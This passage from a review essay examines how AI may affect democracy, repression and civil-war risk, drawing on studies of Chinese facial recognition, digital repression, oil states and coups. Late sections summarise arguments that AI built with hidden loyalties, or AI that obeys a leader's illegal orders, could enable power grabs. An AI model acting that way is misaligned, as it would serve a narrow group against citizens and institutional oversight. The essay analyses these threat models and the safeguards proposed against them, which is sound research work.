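Schroeder and colleagues expect the most immediate danger to come from African governments and their domestic challengers, sometimes with help from foreign powers. Some governments already run online campaigns. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception, and the government then blocked Facebook.

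### Ballot initiatives and other participation

AI can also make it easier for ordinary people to take part in politics. Altman studies procedures that let citizens in some countries force a public vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. AI can draft the legal text, find likely supporters, organise volunteers and write campaign material, which makes such votes cheaper to initiate and probably more frequent. A group without lawyers or rich donors could use AI to reach the ballot for the first time. Altman regards these votes as a safety valve because they give angry citizens a lawful way to challenge a government between elections.

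The same savings could undermine the procedure. Collecting thousands of signatures used to require an organisation with members in many places, so a successful petition was some evidence of broad support. It would be much weaker evidence if a few people with a good AI system could collect the signatures in days. The British petition experiments described earlier give this concern some support. Altman illustrates it with a hypothetical case, set in 2029, in which AI drafts an initiative for mass deportations and wins the vote with fake personas, leading to a constitutional crisis and violent protests.

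The scenario helps show where safeguards could help, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Voters and courts can still reject a badly founded initiative, and opponents can use AI too. The effect probably depends on how divided a country already is. Frequent votes on practical matters could give losing groups other chances to win, but frequent votes on the rights of one ethnic or religious group could entrench the blocs that the Task Force model associates with instability.

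Several chapters in Pournaras and colleagues' handbook propose using AI to explain public documents, gather people's preferences or cast votes for people who delegate them. Pournaras warns in his own chapter that AI voting assistants can be biased, and reports that fairer voting methods, such as those used in the Swiss city of Aarau, reduce the effect of that bias. These projects might help groups that are currently ignored in politics. But their organisers generally depend on a city government that wants to hear from its citizens, and the governments most likely to become autocratic have the least reason to invite them. Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, AI tools run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms, and most of these would also need a government willing to be bound by them.

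## Surveillance, repression and the balance of force

Regimes between democracy and autocracy seem prone to civil war because they can neither satisfy nor suppress their opponents. If AI makes surveillance cheap, such a government might prevent more revolts, but it could also use the same tools against journalists, judges and rival parties.

Watching a population used to take a very large staff. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens, more than most dictatorships could recruit and train. Software that matches faces and reads messages can do much of this work, and general-purpose chatbots can help build it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media and analyse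 screenshots announcing Uyghur rights protests.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches records of unrest with government contracts in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. The unrest data cover 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, which software extracted from news reports. The contracts come from a database of nearly three million signed from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies.

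They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, by comparing each prefecture with itself over time and removing nationwide trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, security agencies signed about 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

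It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They predicted unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather variables and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They then tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where agencies already owned more AI. The table gives their main estimates in standard deviations of unrest.

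| Equipment the prefecture already owned | Extra unrest when weather favours protest | Change in that effect with more equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | +0.92 | −0.23 (borderline) |
| Police AI and cameras together | +0.91 | −0.57 |
| AI bought by agencies other than the police | +0.94 | −0.04 (not significant) |

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI therefore cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Given the last row, it is unlikely that places with police AI were calmer simply because their governments were modern and well run.

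The effect appears only when the weather favours protest. In average weather, more police AI made almost no difference, and prefectures with more AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because their police bought the equipment expecting trouble. A few places dominate the data, since the average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter but the standard deviation was 18.5. If police with better tools also kept protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

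The China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests in China, has recorded a continuing rise across the country (cited in Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*). People still protest over unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution. Surveillance could have reduced protest even so, if there would have been more protests without it.

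### Exports of surveillance technology

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Two years after its first security contract in a restive prefecture, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman conclude that China's exports of facial recognition technology are eroding democratic institutions. Their data cover 1,636 deals, according to Biometric Update's *Scholars propose unified global regulations on facial recognition*. They find that China is more likely than other countries to export the technology, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it. The finding about importers matters most here because weak democracies still have democratic institutions to lose.

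But a leader who plans to weaken the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan, so trade data alone cannot show that the cameras caused the decline. A stronger test would compare buyers with similar governments that wanted the technology but could not get it, for instance because a loan fell through.

### Digital repression in dictatorships

To study dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from V-Dem's expert ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled social media. Few of these practices need AI. Tajikistan and Eritrea, for example, score higher than their technical capacity would suggest, probably because cutting off the internet is easy.

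Protest is a greater danger to dictators than it used to be. It brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16 per cent between 1946 and 2000. Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship's repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 per cent, so a much more repressive dictatorship would probably still face one.

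The effect on survival is less clear. Dictatorships with a score one point higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant under two other methods. Comparing each dictatorship with itself over time gave an effect close to zero. Only 41 dictatorships collapsed in the period, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

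One study found that torture and political killings increased in dictatorships that stepped up digital repression. The study's explanation is that police can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, and that violence against selected people provokes less anger than violence against crowds. In Egypt, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

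### Why better technology for both sides can favour the government

Opponents can use new technology too, and during the Arab uprisings many observers thought they would gain most from it. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to analyse what happens when technology helps both sides. In its model, an authoritarian government decides how much effort to put into preventing an opposition group from forming, and the group decides how much to put into organising. Each side anticipates the other's choice, and new technology makes both tasks easier.

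The government represses more when it expects more organising, because it has more to lose, but the opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its work will probably be wasted. Repression therefore increases when either organising or surveillance becomes easier.

A simple version with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the government stops the group from forming with probability r, which costs it ar²/2. If the group does form, it overthrows the government with probability p, which costs the group bp²/2. Each side values power at 1. Their best choices are:

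r = p ÷ a and p = (1 − r) ÷ b, which together give r = 1 ÷ (1 + ab)

r rises as a or b falls. The table starts with a = 1 and b = 2, then halves the costs.

| Case | Chance that the group cannot form | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 33% | 22% |
| Organising costs half as much | 50% | 25% |
| Organising and repression both cost half as much | 67% | 11% |

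In the second case the government represses more and is still slightly more likely to fall. This fits Dragu and Lupu's conclusion that autocrats would never allow a technology that only made organising easier. They also conclude that governments able to block some tools while allowing others are the most likely to entrench themselves.

In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu (2022) suggest that violent abuses have declined worldwide partly because governments now prevent the mass protests that used to provoke such abuses. Frantz and colleagues found more torture and killing where digital repression increased. Both can be true if surveillance reduces massacres of crowds but makes it easier to hurt selected individuals.

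Dragu and Lupu assume that the government is already authoritarian. An elected government has further reasons to hold back, because judges may forbid the surveillance and voters may punish the government for it. In the simple version of the model, these risks would discourage surveillance in the same way that technical difficulty does. A leader who weakens the courts reduces the risks, and better software reduces the difficulty, so easier surveillance and democratic erosion could reinforce each other.

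### False alarms and poor data

Surveillance software that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one misses real opponents, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of ten million are planning a revolt, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. The police would receive about 101,000 names, only 900 of them plotters. If they raised the threshold until the software flagged half of the plotters and 0.05 per cent of everyone else, the list would shrink to about 5,500 names, but the software would miss the other 500 plotters.

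Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China deals with this by tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly. Their example is the "zero covid" policy, under which local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years because Beijing judged them on keeping order. In November 2022 protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. The economy was also under strain by then, so the reversal is weak evidence about surveillance thresholds.

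The dilemma matters less if false alarms cause the government few problems. A second AI system could read flagged people's messages and clear most of the innocent people without a police visit. Better software can also reduce both kinds of error at once, although it can't predict the behaviour of someone who has not yet decided what to do. And some governments accept false alarms on a huge scale, as China has in Xinjiang, where it monitors the whole Uyghur population.

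Poor data also limit AI's usefulness for repression. Political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, which leaves less useful information for training AI. In his experiment with data on Chinese censorship, software made more mistakes where there had already been more censorship and repression, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The loss of accuracy was greater in crises, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix it. Today's large language models may have less of this problem because they also learn from text written in places where people speak freely.

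A government still needs people to act on what the software finds, and Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) points out that those people can shirk, disobey or defect.

### How activists use the same tools

Activists have had some successes with smartphones and social media. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) describes how young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used them to spread anger about nepotism and forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, exposing corruption and reaching voters outside the state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent in an election.

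These cases show that digital repression often fails, but they are weak evidence about AI because older technology could explain most of what happened. They are also a selection of successes. Movements that the police broke up early rarely become famous, yet they matter most for Dragu and Lupu's argument. Governments, unlike activists, also already hold tax, identity, medical and travel records, which AI makes much more useful.

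### Surveillance in democracies

Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 to 0.16 between 2021 and 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. Scores also rose in some countries that had previously repressed little, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a large part of the reason, because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and location data quickly, and its falling price lets poorer governments afford it. But their measure also covers disinformation and internet shutdowns, so the rise could have other causes.

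In Frantz and colleagues' data, democracies generally used less digital repression than their technical capacity allowed, while dictatorships used more. This restraint depends on courts, legislatures and a free press, which democratic erosion weakens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to tell who is responsible for them, but does not create them. A leader could therefore inherit surveillance systems that a previous government built for ordinary policing and use them for repression.

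### Surveillance of minorities

State discrimination against a minority predicts civil war in the Task Force model, and AI can make such discrimination more thorough and less visible. Carrozza and colleagues describe how the Chinese state combines biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Discrimination can also be unintended. Anastasopoulos warns of "automated majoritarianism" in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*). Software that learns from averages handles typical cases well, he argues, but disadvantages minorities, whose circumstances a human official could have considered.

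Surveillance of a minority probably raises the risk of war by giving the group another grievance, and lowers it by making a rebellion harder to organise. In China, where the state is strong, the second effect seems to be larger. A weak state that bought cameras but lacked disciplined police might cause resentment without gaining control. The Task Force's odds ratio for discrimination predates this kind of monitoring, so it may be too high for strong states and about right for weak ones.

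Forecasters may also miss the change, because researchers who code data from laws and official policies could overlook a welfare or policing system that treats one group worse in practice.

### Drones and targeting in civil wars

Once rebels take up arms, the outcome depends partly on which side can find and hit the other. Drones have changed this in several recent wars, but have not always favoured the same side.

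Armed drones helped the Ethiopian government in late 2021, when Tigrayan forces were advancing towards the capital. The government used drones from foreign suppliers against these forces and their supply lines, and the Tigrayans retreated within weeks. In Myanmar, drones first helped the rebels. Resistance groups adapted commercial models to drop explosives, and in an offensive that began in October 2023 they overran many army posts in the north. The army then acquired more drones and jamming equipment and won back some territory, although Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped it. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces both use drones, and the paramilitaries have used them to strike cities far from the front.

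In Myanmar, the side that adopted drones first had an advantage until the other side caught up. In the long run, governments usually have more money and easier access to foreign weapons. But rebels can keep fighting without matching the army if they have enough drones to make roads and outposts dangerous, so cheap drones may prolong wars without changing who wins. Three wars are too few to establish a pattern.

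AI has probably played a limited part in these results, because human pilots have flown most of the drones. Jamming the link to the pilot is one of the main defences against cheap drones, and AI could help rebels overcome it by guiding a drone to its target after the link is cut. It could help governments by searching large amounts of aerial footage for rebel camps. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, the Israeli military has reportedly used facial recognition in Gaza to identify people at checkpoints and in camera and drone footage. Israel has unusually strong intelligence services, so its experience is weak evidence of what Mali's or Sudan's army could do.

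All these examples come from wars that had already started. Drones might also affect whether wars start, by reducing the number of fighters a rebellion needs. A group with a few dozen drone pilots would not need to recruit thousands of poor young men, so low wages would matter less as a cause of rebellion, while money and foreign backing would matter more.

### AI and weak states

If weak government is the main reason poor countries have more civil wars, as Fearon and Laitin think, AI might lower the risk more through ordinary public services than through surveillance. AI can help a small civil service answer questions in several languages, check tax returns and map buildings from satellite images. During the pandemic, Togo's government and its partners used machine learning on mobile phone records and satellite images to identify poor people for cash payments, because the country had no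 adequate register of incomes. A government that can find and help poor people in remote districts gives them a reason not to support rebels.

Governments can use the same systems to control people. Frantz and colleagues describe how China's "smart cities", which link the databases of many agencies, help the government solve problems faster but also let it refuse jobs, school places or bus passes to particular people. In a partial democracy, one database could strengthen both the state against rebels and the ruling party against its rivals.

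A government that buys AI software still needs staff to act on its output. Carrozza and colleagues emphasise that China's control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. In Iraq, phone tips reduced insurgent attacks when capable forces could respond quickly. A government whose police are unpaid or feared might gain little from surveillance or better records. AI is therefore likely to help governments most where administration is poor but functioning, and least where the state has lost control of its territory.

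### Fewer revolts and easier erosion

These findings suggest that surveillance reduces the risk of revolt but makes it easier for an elected leader to finish eroding democracy. The evidence that it reduces revolt is moderate. Police AI reduced weather-driven unrest in China, and digital repression reduced protest in dictatorships. But these studies measured unrest and protest, and none tested whether surveillance prevents civil war. City camera networks would do little against rural guerrillas, and Frantz and colleagues found no clear effect of digital repression on whether a given dictatorship collapsed.

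Surveillance may also delay revolts rather than prevent them if, as Marshall and Cole argue, hostile factions survive out of sight. When people hide their anger, the government has less warning and less reason to make concessions. Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that constant monitoring can reduce public trust. There might then be fewer small revolts but more large, sudden ones. Seventeen years of data on dictatorships is too little to rule this out.

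The evidence that AI surveillance helps turn democracies into dictatorships is less direct. Frantz and colleagues studied countries that were already dictatorships, so their results do not show how a democracy becomes one. Carrozza and colleagues judge that AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it constrains them, because they can now buy ready-made systems that China took decades to build. Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have all shown interest in such systems. The cost argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a democracy broke down because its government bought surveillance technology.

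Surveillance did not keep Hungary's ruling party in power. Researchers found the government's spyware on journalists' phones in 2021, after V-Dem had stopped classing the country as a democracy, yet voters later removed the party. Eroding democracies still hold elections, and watching opponents does not make a government popular. Surveillance probably matters more once a leader controls the courts and can jail organisers or disqualify candidates without being stopped, a stage Hungary's government had not reached.

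If that is right, the effect of surveillance technology depends on whether it arrives before or after a leader captures the courts. Independent judges can restrict its use, which may limit the harm, but once he has captured the courts, the technology could help him end real competition. Carrozza and colleagues note that a facial recognition network is hard to remove once officials have connected it to national identity records, no matter who is in power, so even a country that votes out such a leader may leave the system in place for the next one.

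## Theories about rulers who need fewer people

Surveillance makes people easier to control, but rulers also have a reason to keep citizens content, because governments have always relied on them to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Many scholars think this reliance is partly why ordinary people gained political rights, and several recent writers argue that advanced AI could weaken those rights by taking over the work. The statistical models cannot be used to test this argument, so the evidence comes from theories of how democracy began and from the history of oil states and coups.

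### Voting rights and the threat of revolt

Britain gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although its rich rulers could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rulers did so to prevent a revolution. In their account, a promise to spend more on the poor would not have been enough, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote made the promise believable.

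In their model, a rich minority governs, and in some years the poor can organise well enough to overthrow it. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The poor prefer to revolt if:

μ × Y ÷ λ > y

Here Y is average income per head, λ is the share of the population that is poor, μ is the share of the economy that survives the revolution, and y is a poor person's income if the rich offer nothing. The left side is what each poor person would get if the poor divided up what survived.

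Suppose 80 per cent of people are poor and earn 100 a year, and the other 20 per cent earn 600, so that average income is 200. If 44 per cent of the economy would survive a revolution and the poor would divide it equally among themselves, each would get 0.44 × 200 ÷ 0.8 = 110. That is more than the 100 they earn now, so the poor will revolt unless the rich offer them something better.

The rich could offer the poor the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that people move their income out of the tax collector's reach if taxes rise too far. If that limit is 20 per cent, a poor majority would tax everyone at 20 per cent and share the money equally. Each poor person would then have 120 every year, made up of 80 in after-tax income and 40 from the shared revenue. This is more than the 110 they would get from a revolution, so democracy prevents one.

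The rich could also keep power and hand out the same money, but they would do so only in dangerous years. In calm years the poor would be back at 100. If q is the chance that any given year is dangerous, and people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, handouts prevent a revolution only if:

120 − 20 × 0.9 × (1 − q) ≥ 110

This requires q to be at least 0.44. If revolt is possible less often than that, the poor know the handouts will soon stop, and only the vote will satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century instead of handing over power.

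AI could change the calculation in opposite directions. The table shows the effects if AI makes the rich richer, and if AI policing makes revolution more destructive or less likely to leave anything worth taking.

| Case | A poor person's income after a revolution | Income without a revolution or concessions | Must the rich concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 110 | 100 | Yes |
| Each rich person's income rises to 700 | 121 | 100 | Yes |
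| μ falls from 0.44 to 0.35 | 88 | 100 | No |
| Both changes | 96 | 100 | No |

In this model, the rich fear the poor but do not need their labour. Replacing workers with AI would not make the rich safer, and it would make revolt more tempting by widening inequality. The model supports the worry about AI only if AI also makes revolt harder. Digital repression has reduced protest in dictatorships, but researchers have not shown that it prevents revolutions.

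It is also uncertain how often fear of revolt led to democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, reviews the evidence. Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere. Haggard and Kaufman examined about 60 moves to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found the kind of conflict the model describes in more than half.

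Treisman found that popular mobilisation came before at least three-quarters of 270 moves towards democracy since 1800. But he judged that rulers deliberately chose democracy in only about a third of them and mostly blundered into it in the rest. The Academy objects that he automatically excluded cases in which one authoritarian elite had already replaced another, which were almost half of the total. Lacher and Wamsley (2023) argue that Acemoglu and Robinson have backtracked since critics attacked their theory.

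### Inequality and wealth that can move abroad

In the 2000 model, nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, let the rich stage a coup. Poor voters could promise low taxes to prevent one, but the rich would have no reason to believe them. High inequality gives the poor more reason to demand democracy but also makes democracy more expensive for the rich, so very unequal countries may swing in and out of democracy or end up under a repressive regime.

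They listed Venezuela among the countries that had consolidated democracy in 1999, the year Hugo Chávez became president. Democracy later broke down there under elected leaders who had won power with the support of poor voters, whereas in the model the rich end it. If AI widened inequality, a breakdown like Venezuela's, which resembles Rau and Stokes's account of erosion, would be at least as plausible as a coup by the wealthy.

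Carles Boix added, in a 2003 book on democracy and redistribution, that the rich accept democracy more easily when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. In the example above, a 20 per cent tax costs each rich person 80 a year after the shared payment. If the threat of moving wealth abroad held the tax to 5 per cent, it would cost them only 20. But democracy would then give the poor only 105, which would no longer satisfy them because they could get 110 by revolting.

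AI wealth is partly mobile. Data centres and power stations are hard to move, but a company can serve customers from another country and record its profits there. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) expects the wealth to be mostly immobile, like oil, so he thinks its owners would resist democracy. If it is more mobile than he expects, they may tolerate elections because elected governments could not tax them much.

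### Soldiers and the vote

Von Knebel puts more weight on governments' need for soldiers than on their fear of revolt. He notes that widespread gun ownership has little connection with democracy around the world, though this is a weak test of whether fear of revolt matters, since protesters can threaten a regime without guns. He argues that rulers who wanted mass armies offered political rights in return for military service. Wars were also expensive, and citizens demanded a say in government in exchange for higher taxes. He cites studies finding that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around the time of major wars.

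Several cases do not fit this theory. Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, decades before it introduced conscription in 1916, and the Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army but no free elections. Countries that stopped conscripting provide more important evidence. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither government took away the vote afterwards. The need for soldiers may have helped people win rights without being necessary for keeping them. However, both governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases do not show what would happen if a government no longer needed people in any of these roles.

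### Arguments that AI ends the dependence

Von Knebel describes two routes from large-scale automation to dictatorship. In the economic one, inequality rises, the middle class shrinks, and a rich elite that no longer needs skilled workers sees democracy as a burden with no benefit. In the military one, leaders with automated weapons no longer need mass armies and can put down revolts cheaply. He adds that AI could help dictators process enough information to run an economy from the centre, which Soviet planners could never do. He acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data on any of this.

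Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies and governments without any elite planning it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. As AI becomes cheaper and better, firms that keep human staff lose to firms that replace them, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that gain from the change then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

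For the state, they trace the effects through three kinds of dependence:

- **Tax.** A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive.
- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government cannot badly mistreat the population they come from. Automated forces would remove both limits.
- **Law.** If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law, officials have less room for discretion, and citizens may find the law too complex to challenge.

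In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be well off and still vote in elections, but have little influence over what the government does. An index based on whether elections are free and fair might miss this loss of influence completely.

Their argument requires AI to outperform people in nearly all kinds of work, including work that people might prefer a person to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also require competition strong enough to defeat governments that want to protect human jobs. Governments have sometimes restrained competition, as with child labour, though it took decades and some countries still have not managed it.

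In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies that earn their money from labour-replacing AI will have little reason to invest in people, just as governments with oil income have little reason to educate their citizens. In an earlier version, Drago argued that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any mental work) is more like coal or oil than the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it.

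The comparison with oil is imperfect because anyone with the files and suitable computers can run a copy of an AI model. If good models remain free to download, the profits may go to the owners of chips and electricity, or competition may lower prices for customers instead. Then a government might have no large stream of income to rely on.

### Oil income and authoritarian rule

Oil states offer the closest evidence on whether governments become less democratic when they do not depend on taxing their citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after controlling for income and other differences. He suggested that oil governments could keep taxes low and buy support, spend more on security forces, and let their countries grow rich without the spread of education and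 skilled jobs that usually comes with growth.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this compares countries that differ in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. They instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found that governments did not become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. In several of their tests, countries became slightly more democratic.

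Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit, but then governments took over the industry. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ before and after this change, they found that oil had hindered democracy only in the later period. This is a reasonable explanation of why the earlier studies disagreed, though the evidence comes from a few decades in which other things also changed, including the end of the Cold War.

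If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI income would depend on who collects it. A government that owned the country's AI industry, or taxed it heavily, would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. Most countries have no leading AI company. Their workers might lose income while the profits went abroad, which would leave their governments poorer but no less dependent on their citizens.

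The oil evidence also mainly covers dictatorships that lasted rather than democracies that fell. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide into authoritarian rule, but those democracies have often been young or poor. This evidence suggests that AI income is more likely to keep existing dictatorships in power than to end democracy in rich countries.

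Oil governments do not necessarily neglect their people either. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf monarchies give their citizens public jobs, free health care and subsidies, but little political power. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provide for people in this way could be the most stable of all.

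### Why coups need cooperation

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Plotters usually command only a small part of the army, so they need the rest to join them or stay in barracks. In a study based largely on coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh found that most officers try to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations early to convince everyone else that they have already won.

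This gives many people a chance to stop a coup. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB tried to take power, but special forces did not storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed in three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly but did not clear it, and 190 legislators voted to end martial law within hours.

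The more people a plot needs, the less likely they are all to cooperate. If a plot needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, all ten cooperate only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If AI systems that always obeyed replaced five of them, the chance would be 59 per cent. If they replaced all ten, the outcome would depend only on whether the plotters controlled the AI. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but the chance would still rise as fewer people had to agree.

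Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's help, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's jobs. They identify three ways a small group could gain control of such systems. A head of state could order the army and civil service to use AI that is openly loyal to him. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then deploy. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else could respond. Davidson also discusses the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

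They do not expect every takeover to look like a military coup, since an elected leader could instead use loyal AI to replace officials who obstruct him. In January 2021, for example, Donald Trump asked Georgia's top election official to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and the official refused. AI that followed the instructions of whoever held office would not refuse such a request. This would weaken a safeguard against takeovers by elected leaders, which Treisman found have become a larger share of democratic failures.

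The argument depends on capabilities that AI does not yet have. AI agents can write code and process documents, but soldiers and police officers still hold buildings, make arrests and guard prisons. The argument also depends on governments handing these jobs to AI without requiring safeguards, such as systems that refuse illegal orders or need approval from several institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend these safeguards, along with checks for hidden loyalties.

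Automation could also reduce military coups, which mostly threaten poor and young democracies. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners control them, do not build their own power bases as generals can. A president with automated forces would have less to fear from his officers. But AI could make it easier for the leaders of any democracy to stay in power illegally.

### Taxes, ownership and citizens' own AI

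One reply to the oil comparison is that governments can tax AI and share the money. *Position* recommends a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which AI use is usually measured, and says governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. But a large AI tax would also create the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the state is funded by AI profits instead of its people's work. The tax would prevent poverty without giving citizens any new power over the government.

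If most citizens owned shares in AI companies, they would receive the profits directly, and the government might still have to tax them. Norway does something similar by investing its oil income in a fund that belongs to the state. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could take their shares unless courts could stop it. Wide ownership therefore seems most useful if countries adopt it while their courts are still independent.

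AI may also help ordinary people hold the powerful to account. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, and that politicians who expected this would make fewer dubious claims. He cites the Brazilian project Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software has searched legislators' expense claims for suspicious payments since 2016. He also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge.

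That improvement was similar to the one from ordinary internet searches, which have been available throughout the recent decline in democracy. Better access to facts may help, but it has not been enough to prevent that decline. Page sets two conditions: the AI must serve the individual using it, and companies must have little central influence over its answers. He also warns that a totalitarian state could assign an AI agent to watch each citizen.

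*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) likewise suggests that AI could give citizens more say in making policy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI might instead create great abundance and freedom.

Democracy may also survive after the conditions that produced it have gone. The Royal Swedish Academy explains that parties, trade unions and other organisations invest in a democratic system and would lose those investments if it fell, so they defend it. It notes that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But comparing only two dates misses breakdowns in between. Germany, for example, lost its democracy in 1933 and regained it only after losing a war, at first only in the west.

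Democratic institutions can also remain in place while losing much of their effect. Acemoglu and Robinson call one version of this "captured democracy". After the American Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but southern landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy for decades by restricting workers' movement, taking the vote away again and using violence. If wealth from AI let a small group do something similar through lobbying and control of the media, the change might not count as breakdown, and forecasting models would then have no onset date to predict.

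### Which premises researchers can check now

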